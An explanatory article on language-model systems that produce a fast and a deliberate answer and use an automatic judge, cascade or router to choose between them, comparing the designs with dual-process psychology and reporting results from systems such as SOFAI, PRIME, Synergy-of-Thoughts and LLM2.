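# Language models that give a fast and a deliberate answer and let an automatic judge choose

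## What is a dual-output system?

A dual-output system is a language model, or a pair of them, that can produce two answers to the same question, together with software, called the judge, that chooses which one to use. (A language model is a program that continues a piece of text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one.) The system produces the fast answer, or novice answer, without deliberation. It produces the slow answer, or expert answer, after deliberation, which may be extended written reasoning, a search, the use of tools, or a call to a stronger model.

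A dual-output system might be asked a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The task is to work out the price of the ball. The fast answer is 10 cents, which comes from subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. This is wrong because, as *Low cognitive reflection predicts honesty for men but not for women* (2018) explains, a 10-cent ball means a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. The slow answer, 5 cents, takes a line of algebra. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05. The judge then has to pick between the two answers without an answer key. This is a split question, meaning that exactly one of the two answers is correct. The judge's choice affects whether the system gets the question right only on split questions.

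The bat-and-ball puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005 to measure whether people get past a tempting first answer. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave 150 new variants of the test's questions to a series of OpenAI models. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 5% of the time. When the line "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" was added, right answers rose to 28% and tempting ones fell to 29%. The rest were other kinds of mistakes, so deliberation replaced some errors with different ones. The wording of the questions seems to have caused many of the errors. When Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, removed the "more than" phrase from the bat-and-ball questions,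 the same model got them all right. GPT-4 later solved 96% of the 150 variants, and 88% when told to give the shortest possible answer. The bat-and-ball puzzle is therefore only an illustration, and it takes a harder question to make a current model's fast and deliberate answers differ.

### Tokens, reasoning and scores

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Ball" is probably one token, while "counterintuitive" might be three or four. The model produces tokens one at a time, and each takes computing time, so the number of tokens in an answer is a rough measure of how much it costs and how long it takes.

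The reasoning a model writes before its answer, such as the algebra in the puzzle, is called chain of thought. It can help because the model produces each new token using the question and everything it has written so far. Once "2x = 0.10" is on the page, the next step is easy. Hagendorff and colleagues compare this to a person working out a sum on a notepad.

A token budget is a cap on how much a model may write. In *Thinker*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained small models to give a first answer within a budget of 1,000 tokens, cutting them off if they ran over, and allowed 6,000 for a slower second attempt.

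A model asked for a short answer may still give a long one. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. The researchers then forced short answers by writing the start of each answer for the model and cutting off its output after a few words. For the most accurate of the 36 models in the study, a commercial one with its reasoning switched off, chain of thought improved accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over the answers it gave when asked to show no working, and by 16.0 points over the forced answers. Anyone building a dual-output system therefore has to decide what counts as a fast answer and enforce it. This is now harder because flagship models no longer let users switch the reasoning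 off.

Judges come in several forms. A reward model gives each answer a score, and is often trained on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. For the puzzle, it might give 0.3 to "10 cents" and 1.8 to "5 cents", and the system would use the answer with the higher score. A verifier assesses one answer without comparing it with another. The one in *Thinker* outputs Yes or No, and should output No for "10 cents".

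Some judges return the probability that an answer is correct. If such a judge is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 answers it rates as 70% likely to be correct are correct. An operator can then set a rule such as "use the slow answer whenever the fast one falls below 60%" and know roughly what the rule will do. If the judge is poorly calibrated, the 60% threshold means very little. Poor calibration is common. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, describes the confidence that language models state in words as notoriously poorly calibrated. Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, reviewed 2,289 studies of selective computation and put the rate of miscalibration at 75% in the work on choosing between whole models.

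### Three ways to arrange the parts

Designs differ mainly in when the judge comes in. In parallel selection it comes last:

1. Send the question down the fast and the slow route at the same time.
2. Wait for both answers.
3. Give the judge the question and both answers.
4. Return the answer that the judge picks.

Generating both answers every time gives the judge the most information, including whether the answers differ. It also uses the most computation, because the system produces two answers to every question, even when they agree. Mai and colleagues leave systems that run every model out of their review because those systems avoid no computation. Best-of-n sampling is similar, but one model writes several answers to a question and a reward model picks among them. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes a system that uses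 best-of-n sampling to improve a small model's answers before turning to a large one.

A cascade puts the judge in the middle:

1. Produce the fast answer.
2. Give the judge the question and the fast answer, often with signs of confidence such as the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens.
3. If the judge accepts the fast answer, return it and stop.
4. If the judge rejects it, produce the slow answer and return that.

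The operator pays for a fast answer every time and for a slow one only when the judge rejects the fast one. In this plain form, nothing checks the slow answer, and the judge never compares the two. The system relies on the slow answer being better than the fast one it replaces.

A router does its work before any answer exists:

1. Give the judge, here the router, the question alone.
2. Have it predict whether the fast route will do.
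3. Produce one answer by the chosen route and return it.

The operator pays for a single answer. One method in *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) has the model itself read a maths question and output true or false for whether the question needs slow thinking. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) takes a less direct approach, estimating from a small model's internal activity the probability that the model will get the question right. Below a threshold, the question goes to a larger model. With the threshold at 0.6, one such pair matched the larger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost. (The paper's own word for this is "cascade", although the choice falls before the small model has answered. Usage in the field is loose.)

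A router chooses a route from the question alone. The bat-and-ball question looks like a trivial sum, so the fast route is a natural choice. The judge in a cascade also has the fast answer, "10 cents", and can add up the prices to get $1.20 instead of the required $1.10. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) points out that a router also can't change its choice once the answer exists, whereas a conventional cascade can reconsider but follows a fixed order of models. The paper's design tries to avoid both limits by allowing the system to stop or call any unused model at every step. Moslem and Kelleher find that production systems often combine routers with cascades.

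### What the operator pays for

The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for one model in two modes on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions that combine images and text. The model got 68.9% right in fast mode, with an average of 263 tokens per answer, and 76.0% right in slow mode, with an average of 1,272. Suppose a judge sends one question in ten to the slow mode, the answers keep these average lengths, and the judge itself uses no tokens.

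| Arrangement | What the judge has to go on | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answer every time | no judge | 1,272 |
| Parallel selection | the question and both answers | 1,535 |
| Cascade | the question, the fast answer, signs of confidence | 390 |
| Router | the question | 364 |

If r is the share of questions that go to the slow route, the cascade uses an average of 263 + 1,272r tokens per question and the router uses 263 + 1,009r. With these numbers, the cascade uses fewer tokens than always running the slow mode until r reaches about 79%. Checking the fast answer before choosing adds only 26 tokens per question when r is 10%.

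This calculation leaves out the judge's own computation. The verifier in *Thinker* may use up to 6,000 tokens, six times the limit for the fast answer and the same as the limit for the slow one. A judge that writes out its reasoning can therefore cancel the savings that justified the cascade. A decision model can avoid this problem because it writes no text and returns probabilities over a fixed set of options in a single pass. Roitman puts the delay of such models at 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a text-writing language model, which can also cost 40 to 400 times more per decision. The gap depends heavily on the hardware and the size of the models.

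### Why anyone wants two answers

Developers usually build dual-output systems to save money and time, which favours routers and cascades. Both give most users a fast answer at low cost. In a cascade, the other users wait for the fast answer, the judge and then the slow answer. Parallel selection saves neither money nor time, because it generates both answers for every user, who must wait for the slow answer and then the judge.

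A dual-output system offers a second chance at being right, and so, to a lesser extent, does a cascade. The benefit can be small. *When to Think Deeply* (He and Feng, 2026) tested a cascade on 5,000 maths questions, and its judge called for the slow answer on 410 of them (8.2%). Accuracy rose from 47.90% to 48.92%, a net gain of 51 questions. The slow answer corrected a wrong fast one on 111 of the 410 questions (about 27%), which implies that it also replaced a correct fast answer with a wrong one on about 60. A second attempt is worth having only if the judge picks the right questions for it. When the researchers picked 410 questions at random instead, accuracy fell to 46.76%, lower than with no slow answers at all.

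If a question has one correct answer and the system produces two different ones, at least one of them is wrong. Noticing this disagreement requires no extra work once both answers exist, and the operator can respond by calling a better judge, asking a person or declining to answer. Only parallel selection provides this warning on every question. A cascade can provide it only after the judge has rejected the fast answer, and a router never can. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both routes can give the same wrong answer, such as "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem.

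### The words "expert" and "novice"

"Expert" and "novice" are descriptive labels, and no paper on language models is known to have introduced the design under those names. The pair of words appeared earlier in robotics. *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) describes robots that learn by imitation. A "novice" policy trains on the choices of an "expert" policy, and an automatic decision rule determines at every moment which of the two controls the robot. One rule the paper discusses measures the disagreement between the two proposed actions and lets the novice act only if it is small enough. The paper's own rule also requires the novice's proposals to be consistent with one another.

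Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, use the same labels for agents in simulated environments and penalize the use of the expert's help. The policy that decides who acts can access the internal state of the novice but not of the expert, which may be a human or another AI system. They compared 23 ways of learning such a policy across 19 environments. No method was consistently the best, and all of them performed substantially worse than the best possible policy.

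In imitation learning, the expert sets the standard, so distance from the expert's action is an error by definition. The analogy with language models fails here, because the slow answer (the "expert") can be wrong when the fast answer (the "novice") is right, as happened on He and Feng's 60 spoiled questions.

"Expert" also has a much more common and largely unrelated technical meaning. In a mixture-of-experts network, an expert is a block of weights (the numbers that a network learns in training) inside a single model. A gating component sends each token to a few of these blocks, sometimes to just one. When the bat-and-ball question passes through such a network, different blocks may process "bat" and "$1.10", but no block produces an answer that a judge could read or compare with another. Only the whole network does, and the same network can give both the fast and the slow answer of a dual-output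 system. The two literatures also share the word "routing", which more often refers to routing tokens inside a network. Of the 2,289 studies that Mai and colleagues reviewed, 1,163 deal with this kind of routing and 672 with routing questions between models.

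## How well does the comparison with System 1 and System 2 fit?

Psychology has better-known names for fast and slow answers. System 1 refers to quick, intuitive thinking, and System 2 to slow, deliberate thinking. Keith Stanovich introduced the names in 1999 as neutral labels for what about a dozen theories had in common, and Daniel Kahneman made them famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Stanovich no longer uses them. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) explain that "System 1" suggests a single system in the brain, although the label covers a mix of processes, from emotional reactions to well-practised habits. They prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing.

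Evans and Stanovich define the two types of process narrowly. A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it needs little working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they think. A Type 2 process depends on working memory and lets people reason from a supposition without confusing it with what they believe. Type 1 processes tend to be fast and Type 2 processes slow, but neither speed nor correctness is part of the definition. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to think that intuition causes all errors and that deliberation always produces the right answers.

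Part of their evidence comes from belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. In experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, people judged whether conclusions followed from premises. One argument had the premises "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive", and the conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes". The conclusion is believable but doesn't follow, and 71% of people accepted it. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form that ended "some millionaires are not rich people". When later experimenters hurried people or made them memorise something at the same time, logical accuracy fell and belief bias grew, whereas guessing would have weakened both. In work that includes a 2000 article on individual differences, Stanovich and Richard West also found that people with higher intelligence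 scores more often give the logical answer on such problems. The link largely disappears when intuition is enough to solve them.

### Intuition first, or both at once

Psychologists disagree about when deliberation starts. Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman favour the default-interventionist account, in which intuition supplies an answer first and deliberation may then override it. In the parallel-competitive account, both kinds of thinking start together, and the person then resolves any conflict between them. Evans and Stanovich trace this account to Steven Sloman, who argued in *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996) that an associative system and a rule-based system can produce different solutions to a problem at the same time.

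A cascade gives a fast answer, checks it, and produces a slow answer only if the check fails, which is the structure of the default-interventionist account. Parallel selection has the structure of Sloman's account, in which both systems run at the same time.

Evans and Stanovich raise two objections to the parallel account, in which both processes run at once. The first is that if both are to contribute, "the fast horse must wait for the slow horse", which throws away the advantage of being fast. The second is that working memory is too scarce to use on every problem. The first objection also applies to a language model system that produces both answers in parallel and then selects one. The second applies only in part, because a person has one working memory, while an operator can rent a second processor at extra expense.

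Routers have no counterpart in either account. Both begin with an intuitive answer that people can't help producing, but a router may skip the fast answer.

### How people notice a doubtful answer

A cascade depends on a good trigger, so it helps to know what makes people stop and think. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews two decades of experiments on this question. In one problem, people choose a tray to draw a marble from and win a prize if the marble is red. The small tray has 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and the large tray has 100, 9 of them red. The small tray gives a better chance of winning (10% against 9%), but many people choose the large one because it holds more red marbles. In a control version, the large tray holds 11 red marbles, so the tempting choice is also the right one.

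People who choose wrongly on problems like the first tend to take longer and feel less confident than they do on the control version. *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013) reports the same drop in confidence among people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle, who half suspect that they are wrong. The effect persists when experimenters impose a deadline or a memory task, which suggests that the doubt arises before any deliberate reasoning. Some studies have failed to find the effect.

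Other experimenters ask for two answers, the first under time pressure and the second after as much thought as the person likes. People who end up right were usually right the first time. De Neys also cites a large study by Lawson and colleagues in which limiting deliberation lowered accuracy across classic bias problems only from 62% to 52%. These findings count against the default-interventionist account, at least the version in which intuition can't reach the logical answer. De Neys concedes that no deadline can rule out some very quick deliberation.

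Researchers also disagree about what triggers the doubt. De Neys thinks that people process the logical answer intuitively. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025) take the opposite view in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, subtitled "All heuristics, no logic". *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* examines a similar rival explanation, in which people use a shortcut that happens to agree with logic. A cascade can use either kind of warning signal if it tracks errors, but a signal based on a shortcut may stop tracking them when the questions change.

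De Neys identifies a deeper problem, which he calls the switch issue. If people notice trouble by comparing their intuition with the deliberate answer, they must already have deliberated, so the comparison can't be what started the deliberation. Adding a "System 3" to monitor the other two doesn't help, because it would also need the deliberate answer. A light preliminary check doesn't help either, because it would have nothing to compare the intuition with unless it could produce the deliberate answer itself, and then heavier thinking would be unnecessary.

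One possible solution is to assume that intuition itself produces several candidate answers. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* describes models in which the relative strength of these competing intuitions determines the final response.

### What would do this job in a machine?

The problem of when to switch from fast to deliberate thinking is easy to see in a cascade. The judge must decide before the slow answer exists, so it can't compare the two answers and needs some other sign that the fast answer may be wrong.

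The most obvious signal for deciding when to deliberate is the model's confidence in its fast answer. Psychologists call the human equivalent the feeling of rightness. Evans and Stanovich report that people who feel sure of a first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. A cascade that relies on a badly calibrated model's confidence will likewise accept some wrong answers without deliberating. Another option, similar to noticing competing intuitions, is to sample several fast answers and check whether they differ, but this would miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

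A judge can also check an answer without producing another one. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), a cascade whose designers based it on the default-interventionist account but did not intend to copy how the brain works. In one version, a small language model writes a plan for a task such as stacking blocks. A separate program simulates the plan and calculates what share of the goals it achieves. If the share is too low and enough time remains, SOFAI calls a conventional planning program. This avoids the switch issue, because simulating a plan doesn't require finding a better one. Adding up the two prices similarly checks an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, but many questions have no such check.

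SOFAI's designers found another solution for a task in which an agent crosses a grid with hidden penalties. After every 25 routes, the controlling module goes back over some recent ones in which the fast solver had chosen a move. It keeps each route up to the first such move and rebuilds the rest using only the slow solver. If the rebuilt routes score much better, the module calls the slow solver more readily from then on. SOFAI therefore does compare fast and slow answers, but on old problems, and uses the result to predict when deliberation will pay on new ones. Over 10 grids with 500 routes each, the combination collected an average penalty of 156, against 208 for the slow solver alone and 622 for the fast one. It took 42% of the slow solver's time. (Its routes were longer than the slow solver's, so it didn't win on everything.)

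A trained judge works on the same principle. Its developers can collect the fast and deliberate answers to thousands of past questions, along with the correct answers, and train it to recognise when the fast answer is wrong.

### Are there really two systems?

Some psychologists think the distinction itself is a mistake. Magda Osman, whom Evans and Stanovich quote, argued in 2004 that the evidence for two systems fits a single system equally well. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) object to sorting mental processes into two types, one unconscious, unintentional, uncontrollable and efficient, and the other conscious, intentional, controllable and inefficient. They argue that nobody has shown that these features occur together, that there are good reasons to expect no correlation between them, and that the features themselves are incoherent.

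*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts one of their examples, the bat-and-ball puzzle, which is the most famous example of System 1 thinking. The answer "10 cents" looks uncontrollable, because no known manipulation makes people come up with a different first answer, such as 8 or 13 cents. Yet it is also intentional, because it comes to mind only if the person intends to solve the problem. It therefore combines a feature assigned to System 1 with one assigned to System 2.

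The defenders, who included Evans, Stanovich and De Neys, replied that the bundles of features were out of date and that a dual-process theory needs only one defining difference. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a difference correlated with nothing else can't predict anything. They also quoted the defenders' papers, which still describe Type 1 processing as fast and undemanding. Their first objection seems too strong, because if deliberation needs working memory, a memory task should disrupt it, and experimenters have tested this. But this answer relies on some features occurring together, which the defenders had said they didn't need. The commentary *Only One?* (2013) had already suggested that the default-interventionist model looks much like the single-process theory that its proponents oppose.

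Engineers can build a dual-output system without settling whether human thinking divides into two systems, because they design the two routes themselves. The dispute matters when they assume that the fast route also has the other traits attributed to System 1, for instance that its short answers must be biased.

It is also unclear whether two routes through one model count as two types of processing. Evans and Stanovich distinguish types from modes, which are styles of Type 2 thinking that vary continuously from quick and casual to slow and careful. The Skywork model in the previous section wrote far more in slow mode than in fast mode but used the same process, so these look like two modes in Evans and Stanovich's sense. A decision model, or a language model forced to answer in a word or two, is a better match for Type 1 because it writes no intermediate steps that could serve as working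 memory. On this view, chain of thought is the fast process with working memory added, which is close to the idea in the title *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*.

### Experts are often the fast ones

The labels "novice" for the fast answer and "expert" for the slow one describe how much effort went into each answer, which is a poor guide to skill. In people, the pattern is roughly the reverse. A chess master sees a good move at a glance, while a beginner has to work through the options. Evans and Stanovich include in Type 1 processing the rules and decisions that people have practised until they are automatic.

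In a 2009 paper, Kahneman and Gary Klein gave two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues worth learning, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through practice with good feedback. Evans and Stanovich similarly distinguish benign environments, which offer useful and familiar cues, from hostile ones. An environment can also become hostile because other people exploit the cues, as supermarkets do when they arrange their floor space to increase spending.

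For a dual-output system, this suggests that the fast answer deserves most trust on familiar kinds of question whose answers someone has checked, and least on unusual or adversarial questions. It also means that how much the system should rely on each answer changes with experience. SOFAI switched back and forth between its solvers for about the first 150 routes, then relied mainly on the fast one. Developers can produce a similar shift in a language model through expert iteration, which trains the model to give directly the answers it first had to reason out.

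### Decision models in psychology experiments

Developers have begun to sell and share models under the name "System One". *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested five of these decision models on 24 established cognitive tasks, many of them classic psychology experiments, and ran three other small models for comparison. Each model received a text description of the situation, the history so far and the permitted responses, and returned a choice or a set of probabilities. Three of the tasks had two versions, one in which the model acted for itself and one in which it predicted what human participants had done. This made 27 tests, and on 26 of them results could be ranked as better or worse.

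In the learning task in the table below, people learn by trial and error which of three responses goes with each item. In the card-sorting task, they must work out a hidden rule from feedback and notice when it changes.

| | Tests reliably better than random choice (of 26) | Learning task, % correct | Card sorting, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 7 | 34.9 | 25.5 |
| CLM | 11 | 36.7 | 25.7 |
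| Intern-Decision | 21 | 77.8 | 27.9 |
| Nox | 23 | 86.3 | 32.1 |
| Jev | 20 | 89.5 | 28.5 |
| People | | 80.2 | 50.0 |
| Random choice | | 33.3 | 25.0 |

The models differ too much for "System One" to describe a common way of thinking. In the harder condition of the learning task, which had six items, people's accuracy rose by 46 percentage points between the first and tenth showing of an item. Intern-Decision gained 61 points and Laya gained 0.2. Even the models that improved weren't learning as people do, since their weights never changed. Every model read each participant's record of earlier trials, and the ones that improved did so by using it.

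All five did badly at card sorting. The text format doesn't fully explain this, because Claude models that reasoned before answering got 64% to 66% right on a sample of 74 decisions. The seven small models that Hou could run directly got 19% to 43% on the same sample, although the method of extracting answers differed.

A planning task called Mouselab bears more directly on cascades, because it tests whether a model looks further before committing. A cascade's judge has to make the same kind of decision, and decision models are natural candidates for that job. In Mouselab, the model could reveal the values along different routes before the program picked the best one. Looking carried no penalty, and revealing everything earned 17.55 points on average. Laya, CLM and Intern-Decision stopped without looking in all 23,750 episodes and earned nothing, while random choice earned 7.01. Nox looked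 once and stopped. Jev revealed 3.3 values on average and earned 8.21. "Stop" was always the first option in the list, so a preference for first options may explain some of the early stopping.

Hou also timed the models and found that Intern-Decision was no faster than the ordinary language model its developers had built it from. When an ordinary model wrote a single token, it took at most about 2% longer than when it chose directly among the options. When the ordinary models wrote at length, they took about 80 times as long in one case and 316 times in the other. The speed came from writing almost nothing and had little to do with any special way of deciding. The extra time also did not guarantee a better answer. At card sorting, one ordinary model scored 31.4% when it chose directly and 25.9% when it wrote freely, partly because many of its written responses were invalid.

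### What is useful and what is only a name

An engineer learns very little from the names System 1 and System 2. Roitman calls large language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write token by token and can reason at length. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* reports the opposite view, that they are only complex System 1 entities, and uses a language model as SOFAI's fast solver. Both labels make sense in their own settings, because a language model is slower than a decision model but faster than a planning program that searches for a solution.

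The useful part of the psychology is the argument about how the two processes fit together, which distinguishes designs that always wait for the slow answer from designs that need a trigger. The switch issue limits what that trigger can be, and the work on expert intuition gives a reason to keep reassessing which questions need the slow route. However, developers can't use the accuracy people lose under pressure to estimate how much a language model loses when it answers quickly. They have to measure that loss for each model and task.

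## How do existing systems produce two answers and choose?

Existing systems differ in how much of an answer they produce before choosing. Some judges assess a finished answer, some assess each step of the reasoning, and some influence every token. The routers in commercial chatbots choose before any answer exists.

### Judging a finished answer

SOFAI, the cascade whose design follows the psychology of fast and slow thinking, has a separate module that makes all the choices. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* sets out the steps:

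1. A fast solver proposes a solution and states its confidence.
2. The module checks whether the solution is good enough, using the solution itself, the stated confidence, the solver's past results and a quality threshold. If the solution passes, or if there is no time for a slow solver, the module adopts it.
3. If the solution fails and the task requires full correctness, the module calls a slow solver.
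4. If the task tolerates a partly correct solution, the module estimates how much a slow solver would gain and what it would cost. It calls the slow solver only if the gain is larger.

SOFAI's grid task, in which an agent looks for a route with few hidden penalties, uses the fourth step. The fast solver picks the move that has brought the best results from the same square. The slow solver compares up to eight moves by their progress towards the goal and avoidance of penalties. To account for the time deliberation takes, the module divides the slow solver's average time per move by the time remaining, then adjusts the result using its reviews of old routes. Time therefore counts more heavily against deliberation as the deadline approaches. When the researchers made the fast solver choose more randomly, SOFAI's gradual shift towards using it weakened, as expected if the module is tracking how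 good that solver is.

In the planning task, the fast solver is Plansformer, a language model that the researchers trained on planning problems. The slow solver is one of two conventional planning programs, FastDownward or LPG. The module accepts Plansformer's plan only if it reaches every goal in the simulation. Before calling the slow solver, the module estimates whether that solver can finish in time, based on the problem's size and the solver's record on similar problems. The researchers tried 100 problems from each of six standard planning domains, with a limit of 60 seconds per solver.

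| | Average time (seconds) | Problems solved (%) | Solved with the shortest plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer alone | 2.21 | 70.8 | 68.0 |
| FastDownward alone | 17.07 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| LPG alone | 0.66 | 100.0 | 45.5 |
| SOFAI with FastDownward | 8.72 | 84.3 | 81.0 |
| SOFAI with LPG | 2.44 | 100.0 | 76.2 |

With FastDownward as the slow planner, the cascade solved more problems than either of its parts and took about half as long as FastDownward alone. LPG, the other slow planner, solved every problem in well under a second on average, and was more than three times as fast as Plansformer, the fast solver. Putting Plansformer in front of LPG therefore made the system slower without solving more problems, so LPG alone is the better choice when any working plan will do. The combination did produce better plans. Plansformer's valid plans were nearly always the shortest possible, while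 fewer than half of LPG's were, so when simulation showed that Plansformer's plan was valid, it was usually better than LPG's.

SOFAI was also compared with FastDownward on 700 block-stacking problems of increasing size. FastDownward was quicker on the easy problems but often ran out of time on the hard ones and returned nothing. SOFAI scored better on the hard problems because it could return a plan that reached only some of the goals, which is a real advantage only if someone can use an incomplete plan.

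Most questions have no simulator, so the judge has to read the answer and look for faults. *PRIME* (Tran, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade of this kind for medical exam questions and for questions that require combining several facts. The cascade divides the work among "agents", each a language model with one job. The Quick Thinking Agent produces the fast answer by breaking the question into smaller questions and answering each in turn, all in one piece of text. This takes longer than giving only the final answer, but it gives the judge intermediate steps to check.

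The judge, called the Reflection Agent, reads the small questions and answers and checks whether each answer follows, whether the evidence supports it and whether the Quick Thinking Agent ignored anything important. If it finds no problem, the system returns the fast answer. Otherwise the system starts the slow route, in which one agent plans what to find out, another searches reference texts, and a third extracts the key facts. Other agents then propose hypotheses, test them against those facts and choose an answer.

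On three medical benchmarks, Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, averaged 86.4% with PRIME, compared with 75.4% with ordinary chain of thought and 81.2% with the best rival search method. In a test on 250 questions, the fast route alone got 80.4% right, the slow route alone 86.0%, and the full cascade 87.2%. The slow route therefore accounts for most of the gain. The cascade beat the slow route by only three questions, too few to show that choosing between the routes improves accuracy. The result does suggest that PRIME can skip the slow route on many questions without losing accuracy.

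Tran and colleagues also recorded what the Reflection Agent did with 500 questions from Amboss, a question bank for medical students and doctors. The set had 100 questions at each of five difficulty levels.

| Difficulty | Fast answers accepted | Wrong among these | Questions sent to the slow route | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 88 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Easy | 82 | 6 | 18 | 4 |
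| Medium | 70 | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Hard | 50 | 22 | 50 | 18 |
| Very hard | 56 | 36 | 44 | 20 |

PRIME's Reflection Agent sent more of the harder questions to the slow route, but it performed poorly on the very hard ones. It called for deliberation less often on these than on the hard ones, and 36 of the 56 fast answers it accepted were wrong. Across all five difficulty levels, 77 of PRIME's 125 mistakes were fast answers that the agent had accepted. Tran and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agent correctly identifies when intuition is insufficient. Two medical experts rated the agent's output correct on 91 of 100 questions from a different exam set, MedQA, so its reliability may depend heavily on the difficulty of the questions.

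The table can't show which route is better at a given level, because the two routes answered different questions. The slow route received only those on which the fast answer had looked doubtful, and these were probably harder than the rest. On easy questions, the slow route got 78% right and the fast route 93%. Tran and colleagues take this as a sign that deep reasoning is often unnecessary for simple tasks, but the gap may instead reflect the difference in difficulty. A fair comparison requires running both routes on the same questions, as in the 250-question test.

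### Judging each step

A judge that waits for a finished answer can't stop an early mistake from spoiling everything after it. In 2024, Shang, Li and colleagues, in *Synergy-of-Thoughts*, described a system that judges the reasoning one step at a time. Three small language models each propose the next step, look at one another's proposals and revise their own. Each model then scores every proposal from 0 to 5, and the system averages the scores:

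V(a) = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3

Here V(a) is the confidence in proposal a, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores from the three models. If the best proposal's average score is above a threshold, the system adopts that proposal. Otherwise, a large model (GPT-4 in the experiments) rewrites it. The slow answer therefore corrects the fast one, whereas in PRIME and SOFAI the slow route is a separate process.

One of the paper's examples is the question "How can I develop my critical thinking skills?" The first step is to write an outline. The three outlines have average scores of 2, 2 and 3, all below the starting threshold of 3.5, so GPT-4 rewrites the best one. The second step is to write the answer from that outline. The three answers have average scores of 4, 1 and 3, and the system accepts the one that scored 4 without calling GPT-4.

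The threshold rises by 10% every time the system accepts a step from the small models, because a long run of unchecked steps is more likely to contain a mistake. It goes from 3.5 to 3.85, then to about 4.2. If the increases compound, the threshold passes 5, the highest possible score, after four accepted steps, and GPT-4 would then have to intervene.

The rule checks only whether the best average score is high enough, although Shang and colleagues present it as a test of whether the small models' intuitions conflict. In the example, the system accepts one of three answers that received very different scores. It would also accept a wrong step that all three models proposed and rated highly. Using different models reduces this risk if they make different mistakes. On the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the system solved 73% of problems with three different open-weight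 models. With three copies of the same model, it solved between 61% and 67%, depending on the model.

The system gave the best results on all six tasks in the study and cost 38.3% to 75.1% less than the next most accurate method. Those savings are relative to expensive methods. On the Game of 24, for example, the runner-up was Tree of Thoughts, which uses GPT-4 to explore many lines of reasoning. It solved 64% of problems for $23.37, while the version of the new system with open-weight models solved 73% for $13.14. But that version cost more than a single GPT-4 chain of thought on five of the six tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the single chain scored 87.8% for $9.58, and the new system scored 93.4% for $12.91. The comparison shows that the system reaches the accuracy of heavy reasoning methods for less money, but not that adding small models makes an ordinary GPT-4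 answer cheaper.

### Intervening in the choice of tokens

A judge can also act before a single step is complete. To choose its next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2*, added a verifier that changes the scores before the model makes its choice. A cut-off first removes every token that is much less likely than the most likely one. The verifier then scores each remaining token, and the system computes:

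new logit = model's logit + β × verifier's score

The number β sets how much influence the verifier has. Suppose a model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.5 and the right one 0.4. The wrong token's logit is higher by log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. If the verifier gives the wrong token −1 and the right one +1, and β is 0.25, the right token gains 0.5 on the wrong one and moves ahead. (The logarithms here and below are natural logarithms.)

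Yang and colleagues trained the verifier on pairs of tokens. At each point in a correct solution, they used the token that came next as the good example. To find a bad example, they had the model continue several times from each of several other likely tokens and chose one that rarely led to a correct final answer. Checking the continuations matters because a different token isn't necessarily a mistake.

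The verifier raised the GSM8K score of a small Llama 3 model, with about a billion parameters, from 50.3% to 57.8%. The score of an 8-billion-parameter model rose less, from 85.8% to 88.0%. Answers took about 1.2 times as long. The slowdown was small because the verifier runs only when more than one token survives the cut-off. A version that learned from the small model's own correct solutions reached 59.7%. For comparison, Yang and colleagues had the same small model write 20 complete solutions to each problem and used a verifier to pick the best. This method scored 57.6% and could take up to 20 times as long.

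In LLM2, Yang and colleagues call the language model System 1 and the verifier System 2. But LLM2 isn't a dual-output system by the definition used here, because it produces only one answer, which the verifier steers.

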